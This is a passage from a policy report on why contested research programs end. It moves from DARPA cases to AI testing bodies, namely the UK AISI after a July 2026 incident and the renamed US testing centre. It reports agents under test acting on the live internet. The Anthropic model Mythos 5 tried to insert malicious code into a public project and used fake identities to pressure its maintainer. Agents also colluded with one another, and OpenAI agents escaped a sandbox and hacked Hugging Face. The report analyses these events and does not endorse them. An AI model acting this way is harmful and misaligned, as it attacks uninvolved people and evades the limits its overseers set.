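The content of the replies may matter more. The Pentagon's spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, directly answered the accusation about the anthrax work, while DARPA only defended the accuracy of markets. The hospital experiment suggests why a reply like DARPA's might fail, since readers became angrier when Robert seemed to seriously consider a taboo trade-off. Still, this is only one pair of cases, and the September 11 attacks, a week after Clarke's briefing, changed the politics more than her reply could have.

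Responding well to criticism was not enough to save DEEP VZN or TIA. Senator Jim Risch still opposed DEEP VZN after the aid agency added stricter safeguards. TIA's managers met the deadline for the report Congress had asked for, but lost the vote four months later.

A change of governing party explains few of the stops. The same administration started and stopped TIA, and its party controlled both chambers of Congress when the office closed. Camelot and DEEP VZN each began and ended under one president. The Clinton administration began secret biodefence work that the Bush administration continued. Only the 2025 restrictions on gain-of-function research clearly followed a change of party, although the previous administration had already tightened the rules.

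This is compatible with the statistical finding that US agencies are more likely to close when their founders' opponents are in power. Closing an agency usually takes planning and political allies, but an official can cancel an early research project quickly, and may have more reason to do so when it embarrasses the official's own side.

### Were the critics simply right?

Perhaps officials stopped these programs because the objections were sound. Critics of PAM had good reason to worry about leaks and manipulation. TIA's outside reviewers called it flawed. A gain-of-function accident could in principle kill millions. If a program's design is bad enough, it is better to stop it before more people depend on it.

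DEEP VZN best supports this explanation. Experts advised the aid agency to end the program, but the agency tried stricter safeguards first and took more than a year and a half to decide. That looks more like a judgment about risks and benefits than a reaction to headlines.

The timing of the other decisions makes them look less like careful judgments of merit. The Pentagon cancelled PAM before anyone in Congress had checked the senators' claims. Congress closed TIA before the Inspector General and the outside committee published their findings, and both recommended ways to fix the research. Lawmakers could have waited a few months for that advice and kept the ban on deployment in the meantime.

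Similar programs met different fates, which suggests that merit did not decide the outcome. NIMD raised many of the same privacy concerns as TIA but continued without a public debate. The Human Terrain System lasted for years despite documented fraud and harassment, which was stronger evidence of failure than anyone had against PAM.

Critics of TIA wanted more protection for innocent people, but officials ended the research on hiding those people's identities and kept some of the search tools. The 2025 suspensions stopped tuberculosis studies that even opponents of gain-of-function research had not asked to stop. Officials guided mainly by merit would have tried harder to separate the dangerous work from the rest.

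But blame can depend partly on a program's merit. A sound objection is harder to answer than a false one, so it should create more lasting blame. Objections to gain-of-function research keep recurring partly because nobody can show that the risk is negligible. Officials can also make the right decision for selfish reasons. The cases give fairly good evidence that PAM and TIA ended before anyone had properly assessed them, but they don't show that either should have continued.

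### How much can nine cases prove?

With so few cases, a meaningless trait can easily look like a good predictor. If a coin toss decided whether each of the nine programs had a trait, the chance that the trait would match the outcome in at least seven of them is 46 in 512, or about 9 percent. With eight such independent traits, the chance that at least one would do that well is 1 − 0.91⁸, or about 53 percent. Having a powerful user, the best of the eight predictors here, clearly matches only five cases. ACE contradicts it, and the other three are mixed or unknown.

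The evidence is weaker still because the cases are not independent. PAM and TIA shared an office, a leader and many of the same opponents in Congress. The two programs that outlasted a controversy were both tied to national defence and benefited from a war or a recent attack. We can't tell whether their users saved them, or whether politicians at the time would have protected almost anything that seemed to help soldiers.

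Knowing which programs survived can also bias the scores. A scorer may assume that a surviving program must have had a powerful user, or that a cancelled one must have been easy to describe badly. A fairer test would have people score a large set of programs from documents written before any controversy, without knowing which ones survived.

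## Why did UK government testing of AI survive an incident involving real people?

In July 2026, AI models under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. AISI halted its riskiest cyber tests for about nine weeks, then resumed most of its work under tighter controls. The institute probably survived because ministers already relied on its advice, nobody found any real-world harm, and closing it would have left the same models with the companies that made them.

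### What AISI can and cannot do

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched AISI, originally called the AI Safety Institute, at a summit on AI safety in November 2023, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. Its first task was to test advanced models for harmful capabilities before and after release. The government had little expertise to build on, with only one AI researcher in the responsible department when AISI's chair arrived in Whitehall in June 2023. Within a year AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

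In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracting skilled staff despite paying less than companies do. AISI's current budget is harder to establish. The government's latest Budget added £500 million for testing advanced AI, AI-powered cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), gives no separate figure for AISI.

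AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or to block a release. Companies choose to share unreleased models with it and to let it switch off their safeguards, so a company could end AISI's early access to its models by declining to share the next one. AISI also depends on ministers, who could close it as they can other units in their departments.

### Why the tests were so permissive

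AISI measures AI models' hacking ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It gives a model a task, such as finding a protected piece of data, and the model works as an agent, carrying out many steps without human help.

Companies normally run filters, called classifiers, that block dangerous behaviour. A test with the filters on would partly measure how good the filters were. AISI wanted to know what the model itself could do, since a criminal might find a way round the filters. It allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools.

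Both choices were common practice among testers, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. But AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

### What happened in July 2026

AISI ran one challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, an agent went beyond the limits of the test and took action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

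| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

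Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 percent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. These figures are poor estimates of how often either model would act this way elsewhere, partly because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had set up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. This mistake only partly explains the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

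The agents stayed inside their sandbox, the environment that kept them away from AISI's other systems, and used the internet access that AISI had given them.

### From detection to restart

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines involved. It also cut off internal access to its most capable models. But the agents had been taking unsanctioned actions since 25 July. AISI caught them through its general security monitoring because it had no system for watching the tests as they ran.

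AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had already told GitHub, the software platform the agents had used, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users they had contacted. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the agents' behaviour. It also described the incident as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and said it had come to light in a controlled evaluation. That description is generous, because the people the agents approached had not agreed to take part in a test. AISI also wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

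AISI said in the same report that it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. No findings had appeared by early December 2026. The most detailed accounts of the incident therefore come from two organizations with reputations to protect: AISI, which ran the test, and Anthropic, which made the model that caused most of the trouble.

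The riskiest cyber tests stayed on hold through August and September, but AISI found a safer way to study the same behaviour. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, used language models to simulate everything the agent could reach, so none of its actions affected anyone. GPT-6 Astra, a new OpenAI model, attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two of its predecessors. AISI tested the model before its public release, with its classifiers off, so at least one major company was still willing to give AISI that kind of access after the incident.

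AISI announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. In AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it listed three changes that it had committed to making before it restarted the riskiest tests:

- tighter controls on internet access;
- monitoring of tests as they run;
- a reassessment of how it designs tests and the environments in which they take place.

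AISI said it had made all three with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, though it described this as one phase of a longer effort. Internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The 2014 pause in gain-of-function research lasted more than three years. AISI could move much faster because it only had to repair its own test environment, while officials in 2014 had to write a policy for a whole field. AISI itself set the conditions for restarting and announced that it had met them. The NCSC's involvement is some reassurance, but a published outside review would have given the public more reason to trust the decision to restart.

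### The other incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their own incidents before AISI disclosed its incident. In the best documented of these, OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A day after AISI's disclosure, Reuters carried a report that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during testing.

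In another case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 30 September a U.S. Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI", where METR's president testified about the Hugging Face hack and similar risks across the industry. The written testimony is *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026).

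### How ministers, MPs and the press reacted

Some early press coverage blamed the models. Moon (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*, named the two companies' models in its headline and mentioned AISI only as the tester. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* relied heavily on AISI's own account, including its request that readers interpret the incident "with caution and nuance".

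The government formally responded on 7 September in *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament by the minister for AI (Narayan, 2026). Narayan treated AISI's incident as one of several that summer and said that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. This implicitly criticised AISI, a government body, for not following the government's own best advice. But Narayan did not propose to restrict the institute. He described how it was improving its security and said it would provide expertise for new cyber security rules. He also pointed to £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to help the government respond to incidents involving AI agents.

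AISI's responsibilities then grew. On 22 September Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the UK to working towards standards for the secure development of advanced AI, and AISI took a leading part in that work. In October AISI assured companies in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". AISI needs companies' goodwill, so it had good reason to offer that assurance, but the assurance also shows how little AISI could do if a company ignored its advice.

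MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed this weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November as the first report of a long inquiry into AI. The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" and wanted the government to protect and strengthen AISI's access to talent and companies' voluntary cooperation with it. But the committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

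The committee made recommendations on ten gaps in the UK's protections. Several of these bear directly on AISI's position:

- The government has no statutory power to obtain access to models.
- Nobody independently verifies companies' claims about safety.
- Companies have no general duty to report AI incidents.
- The government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's release.

The committee also proposed a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm. It said recent incidents, including agents breaking out of test environments, were among the reasons people might not trust AI. But it responded by calling for more government oversight of AI, with a central role for AISI's expertise.

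Journalists and policy writers were less sure about AISI's future. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in The House magazine, Taylor (2026) asked whether it was still fit for purpose and described it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought AISI had been highly effective, but that its way of working, built around early access to the most advanced models, was under threat. They wanted it to prove its value beyond its relationships with the leading companies. Both articles raised the question of whether AISI had enough influence, which a more secure test environment would not resolve.

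Burnham gave AISI its strongest public endorsement in evidence to a committee of senior MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it stressed that uncertainty was high. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham called the institute "a global asset", according to the transcript that Byrne (2026) published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He offered its expertise to other countries, and his office said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

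At the same session, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the November report, asked Burnham whether companies would cooperate. Byrne said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the companies directly and that some wanted governments to intervene. That may be true, but a company can support intervention and still withhold information that would embarrass it.

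### Testing after the restart

AISI was soon publishing major results again. In early December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range it had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). AISI had again switched off the safeguards. Both models broke into the simulated company network in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

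The result is good evidence that AISI still runs demanding tests and still gets the access it needs from OpenAI, but weaker evidence that it has fixed its procedures. A set-up error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, even though in August it had promised extra checks on how it specified its tasks. The error seems only to have made the test easier, but an earlier set-up mistake had contributed to the July incident.

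### Which explanation for AISI's survival is most convincing?

AISI faced much less hostility than the Policy Analysis Market, which two senators set out to end. Nobody with authority over AISI tried to shut it down after the incident, serious as it was. Neither Narayan nor the committee proposed closing the institute, and most of the published criticism was about its lack of power.

The lack of proven harm must have helped, and it was partly luck. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, people who used the software might have suffered, and ministers would have had to explain why a government body had given an AI model internet access with its safeguards off. Even then, they might have kept AISI and replaced its leaders, but we can infer little from the actual incident about how they would have reacted.

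Early disclosure probably helped too, because reporters first heard about the incident from AISI and largely repeated its explanation. By contrast, OpenAI's delay in telling Australia made a bad incident look worse. AISI may have had little choice about disclosure, however, because some of the agents' activity was already visible on a public website, where someone had openly challenged the malicious code. Anthropic's cooperation may have mattered as much as the timing. It published its own assessment on the same day as AISI's follow-up investigation and called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". If Anthropic had blamed AISI instead, it could have started a damaging public argument.

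The incidents at other companies made AISI's failure look like part of a wider problem with AI agents. They could also have led ministers to stop all tests with safeguards off, much as officials paused gain-of-function experiments after the 2014 laboratory accidents, even though those experiments had played no part in the accidents.

Stopping an experiment that would make a virus more dangerous may prevent the more dangerous version from ever existing, but AISI tests models that companies have already built. Without AISI, those companies would still have run their own tests and released their models, and the government would have known less about the risks. The incident therefore strengthened the case for testing while exposing faults in how AISI did it. This explanation fits Narayan's statement and the committee's report, which treated better control of AI as the remedy.

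AISI's later findings supported its purpose but came too late to explain why the government stood by it. In the follow-up investigation of 23 October, AISI (2026) replayed the July scenario and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often, which makes it harder to dismiss the original behaviour as confusion about whether it was in a simulation. By then, Narayan had already backed the institute and AISI had restarted most of its tests.

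Research programs that outlasted a controversy had users who wanted their results, and AISI fits this pattern. The government already supported it, and it gave ministers expertise that their departments had lacked in 2023. It had also survived the change from Sunak's Conservative government to a Labour one, whose leader, Burnham, credited Sunak with founding it. Still, supporting AISI was fairly easy for ministers in September, when nobody had identified a victim and the worst-behaved model belonged to an American company.

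## Why has the US government's AI testing centre been weakened but not closed?

The Trump administration has weakened the US government's AI testing centre by removing a director, restricting what it publishes and giving the main decisions about advanced models to security agencies. Officials would have gained little by closing it. The centre costs about $15 million a year, nobody has to follow its advice, and OpenAI, one of the companies it tests, wants it to have more money. None of these changes followed a public outcry over the centre's methods.

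### Three names for one centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. These agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and did not cover other leading companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

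In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) said CAISI would be the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. Robertson reported in *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* that the centre was also supposed to "ensure US dominance" of AI standards. Its staff kept testing models, but the official emphasis moved from safety to innovation and national security.

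Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes an order telling the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre's second renaming followed that order, and by November 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The renaming seems to have changed the centre's vocabulary more than its work. One of the first documents under the new name is draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI model's help.

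The president's party had changed since the centre's founding, and no statute protected it. Lewis linked both features to a higher risk of closure. But renaming the centre let the new administration keep its staff and tests while dropping the previous administration's name for it.

### A director removed and a web page deleted

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, then dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the department's account that it had decided to go in another direction while Burns was still completing his paperwork. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him four days into the job, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. According to MeriTalk, the *Washington Post* also reported that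 the White House acted after realising where he had worked.

Both versions could be true, since the department may have carried out a White House decision. But only the second explains why officials picked someone and then changed their minds so quickly. If that version is right, they objected to his former employer and had no complaint about the centre's tests.

The next director, Chris Fall, began by expanding the centre's testing. On 5 May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* said the centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Companies often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House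 pivots toward safety* (2026) called the expansion a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) that an error message had appeared in its place, and the link later led to the centre's own site. Officials did not immediately explain the deletion. The Next Web cautioned in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* that the testing might well be continuing, and two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that it was continuing.

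### How the June order divided the work

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate system for testing how well AI models can hack. The text, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cyber defence agency, CISA, develop a classified test of models' hacking ability.
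2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who volunteer give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

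The order does not mention the centre. The three lead agencies must consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they design the system, but the NSA director does not have to consult either official before designating a model. Commerce's limited role was itself a late addition, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. A May draft left out the commerce secretary and allowed the government up to 90 days with each model.

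The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it created no new federal test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That testing still depends on the centre or the companies themselves.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the new system could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA would both set the standard and judge models against it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, should check the assessments. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This division seems sensible, because outsiders with security clearances could check a classified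 test without revealing it.

### What did the centre stop publishing?

The administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments in June, according to Transformer. In November the Associated Press reported more broadly that the centre had "stopped publishing its research", in a story carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The centre's publications contradict the broader claim. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* covers a Chinese model that the centre finished testing on 8 July, after the reported halt. NIST also lists a notice about a later Chinese model, released in August, as well as joint work with AISI and guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing. The draft guidance on uplift is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

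The halt was therefore partial or temporary. Nobody has published the instruction, so its exact scope is unknown, but it probably applied mainly to American companies' models. That would let the government publicise the weaknesses of Chinese products but not those of American ones. A better reason for some of the silence is that a detailed account of what an unreleased model can break into might help attackers, but that would not justify withholding a short summary of the results.

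### From Fall's resignation to the White House

The centre's tests also had little influence on the government's most important AI model decisions of mid-2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic system days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among people with access to the president. One was Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who did not usually handle AI policy day to day, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). She and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access.

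Fall resigned in July after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in November.

A White House official said the agencies named in the June order finished their voluntary testing framework by its deadline at the start of August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). By then, AI agents had broken into real companies. CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework as of 10 September. Later that month, the president asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration did not say how it would monitor them.

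In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current employees. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the former officials' account is the only evidence for this arrangement.

### Reconciling the budget figures

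News reports give the centre's budget as either $10 million or $15 million because only some of them include a loan. Congress provides $10 million a year. The centre is also borrowing $10 million over two years from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, which adds $5 million in 2026 and brings that year's total to $15 million.

Comparisons with AISI's budget differ for the same reason. The Associated Press says the centre's $10 million is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies about $80 million for AISI. Transformer uses the $15 million figure and says AISI has almost six times as much, which implies a little under $90 million, so the two comparisons are consistent. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as the centre.

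Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. This comparison is less conclusive, because the centre may have found less or may have reported its findings privately, particularly if some of the work was classified.

### Who defended the centre?

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House in late June asking it to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reprints the letter. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers and AI companies, and that the centre's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek help American businesses avoid unsafe products. He also praised the NSA's expertise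 and wanted it and the centre to work together.

Budd presented the centre as an asset in the competition with China, which made it easy for a Republican to defend. He addressed his 2026 letter to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, and copied Lutnick, Bessent, Wiles and the head of the NSA (Budd, 2026). He apparently did not think the Commerce Department could settle the matter alone. The centre continued to report on Chinese models, the work he stressed most, but there is no evidence that his letter was the reason.

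OpenAI urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company has commercial reasons for this, since a respected government tester could reassure its customers. The centre also had a good technical reputation. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as their developers intend.

### What would the bills change?

Lawmakers drafted two measures in 2026 that would give the centre a legal basis. The table follows Transformer's account from July.

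| Measure | Funding | Effect on the centre | Progress by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | $20 million | Writes its existing work into law and orders a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more powers | Considered by the House science committee in late June |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Moves it out of NIST but keeps it in the Commerce Department, where it would license and oversee the outside auditors of AI models | Discussion draft, not introduced |

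The first bill would mostly protect what the centre already does. Its sponsors could not offer more than $20 million because the House limits spending in new bills. The second, a draft bill, would give the centre some power over companies, which would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. The draft had almost no chance of passing in the current Congress because most Democrats disliked a provision that would override state AI laws.

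A statute would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself make officials listen to it. Transformer mentions no duty to publish in either measure, so a future administration might still be able to keep the centre's findings from the public.

Neither measure appears to have become law by early December. That month, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) reported that Congress had three broader proposals to regulate advanced AI but had enacted none of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. A new regulator might absorb the centre or leave it with less to do.

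In July, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that Congress might do nothing until "some scary thing happens", then suddenly want to strengthen the centre. The AI incidents of that summer increased interest in regulation, but the centre received no new powers as a result.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December, reports emerged that the NSA had intervened in AI companies' own research. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The NSA asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *New York Times* story based on unnamed sources.

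VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. By this account, private talks had been going on since the summer. The companies had told both the NSA and the centre that they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and use it.

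The objection was to what the research might reveal rather than to its methods. Cryptographers routinely test codes by trying to break them, and the NSA does this too. The senators who attacked the Policy Analysis Market, by contrast, objected to the betting itself. When only the findings are sensitive, officials can ask researchers to restrict access to them and may not need to end the work.

The request also does not meet the definition of an abrupt cancellation. It came before any public controversy, and the government was not funding the research, so it had no contract or grant to end.

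In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies addressed the danger of a leak but did not mention the reported request or announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and decided not to publish their methods. They also defended the testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. Both companies plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer NIST standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by the weaknesses.

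This secrecy is easier to justify than the deletion of a web page about testing agreements, but it still left the public with confusing information. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both could be correct if the danger is serious but not immediate. Outsiders cannot judge this because the companies have not said which algorithms are affected.

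### Does the centre gain from being closer to power?

Some people think that reporting to the White House could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Events in mid-2026 support this view, because the centre ran tests while people closer to the president made the decisions. The security agencies also seem to have influence over companies. VandeHei reports that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models and that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several, even though the June order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. VandeHei also calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models. That undervalues the centre's specialists, but the NSA does have far more people and better access to secret tools.

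Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the president or a favoured company. There is no public evidence that this has happened at the centre. But Burns's removal suggests that the White House will let its view of one company affect who runs the centre, and the halt to publication makes any interference with the findings harder to detect. Still, less public information has been lost than when work from Total Information Awareness moved into secret programs.

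AISI's experience suggests that a testing body can work closely with political leaders and security agencies and still publish. Its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, and a former official from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became its interim director in 2025. It has published unflattering results about named American models. The US centre could therefore move closer to the White House and continue to publish, if the administration allowed it. The arrangement reported in November does not guarantee that the centre could keep publishing. Because the arrangement is informal, officials could use it to soften a finding, or stop consulting the centre, without leaving a public record.

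## What should organisations that test AI for dangerous capabilities do?

They should find an agency that needs the results, decide in advance what would make them pause, and drop anything offensive that the work doesn't require. Several other measures probably help, though the evidence for all of them comes from a handful of cases. Organisations should not use any of these measures to prolong a program that is no longer useful or safe.

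### Is AI testing a kind of gain-of-function research?

If research that makes bird flu more transmissible is a good comparison, AI testing will probably face the same cycle of pauses and restrictions. Both kinds of work may bring out a danger in order to study it, and a critic can describe either in one alarming but roughly accurate sentence, such as "Scientists help bird flu spread between mammals" or "Officials switch off an AI's safeguards and tell it to hack."

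In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, already likened AI development to gain-of-function research and called that summer's incidents "lab leaks". He described the attacks by Anthropic's Mythos 5 without mentioning that a British government body was running the test. He wanted mandatory incident reporting for companies and federal cyber testing that covers models they use only internally, but not a ban.

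In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Rasmussen (2026) retold the AI companies' incidents as a satire about viruses escaping from rival laboratories. She objected that virologists must obey institutional, local and federal rules while AI companies regulate themselves, which would make the comparison unfair to virology.

Writers on AI safety use the label "gain-of-function" more narrowly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) reserves it for research that creates a dangerous ability by new methods, which excludes adjusting an existing model with standard techniques. If the work needed to produce the ability is original enough to be accepted at an academic conference, it is "arguably comparable" to gain-of-function research and may need very high security.

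A forum post, *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, proposed a broader definition covering any ability no sensible person would want an AI to have, such as recognising whether it is in real use. One reply rejected the label because all technology gives matter new functions, so only the danger of the function counts. Another pointed out that biologists don't apply the term to a bacterium that gains the ability to make insulin. It said AI researchers would first have to decide which functions are dangerous. That is good advice, but a list alone won't be enough. The US government's 2026 policy on pathogens lists seven outcomes, and specialists still have to guess which experiments will produce them.

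The label fits most government testing poorly, because a company has usually already built the model, and cancelling the test would not remove the danger.

A closer comparison is a laboratory that handles a dangerous virus found in nature, where the staff have to contain the virus even though they haven't made it any worse. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised in the think tank CSIS's guide *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the agents that hacked Hugging Face first used a previously unknown software flaw to escape the isolated environment of an OpenAI test. Even a test that goes well can spread danger. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that other people could train models on a published set of dangerous tasks, or copy the techniques that testers used to draw out an ability.

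The politics of AI testing also differ from those of virology. A virologist usually already has the virus, but an AI tester depends on a company that can withhold its next model after an embarrassing result. According to the funder Open Philanthropy, outside testers already face significant limits on access, and tighter security will make access harder. The results can also embarrass a government that has praised or bought the model. Quiet pressure may therefore be a bigger threat to AI testers than public outcry. The US testing centre lost some of its freedom to publish even though there was no public campaign against its methods.

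### Research that trains a model to misbehave

The label fits better when researchers deliberately train a model to behave badly. They call the result a "model organism", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares it to a laboratory mouse with an induced disease. Researchers know what is wrong with the model, so they can check whether a safety method finds or fixes the fault.

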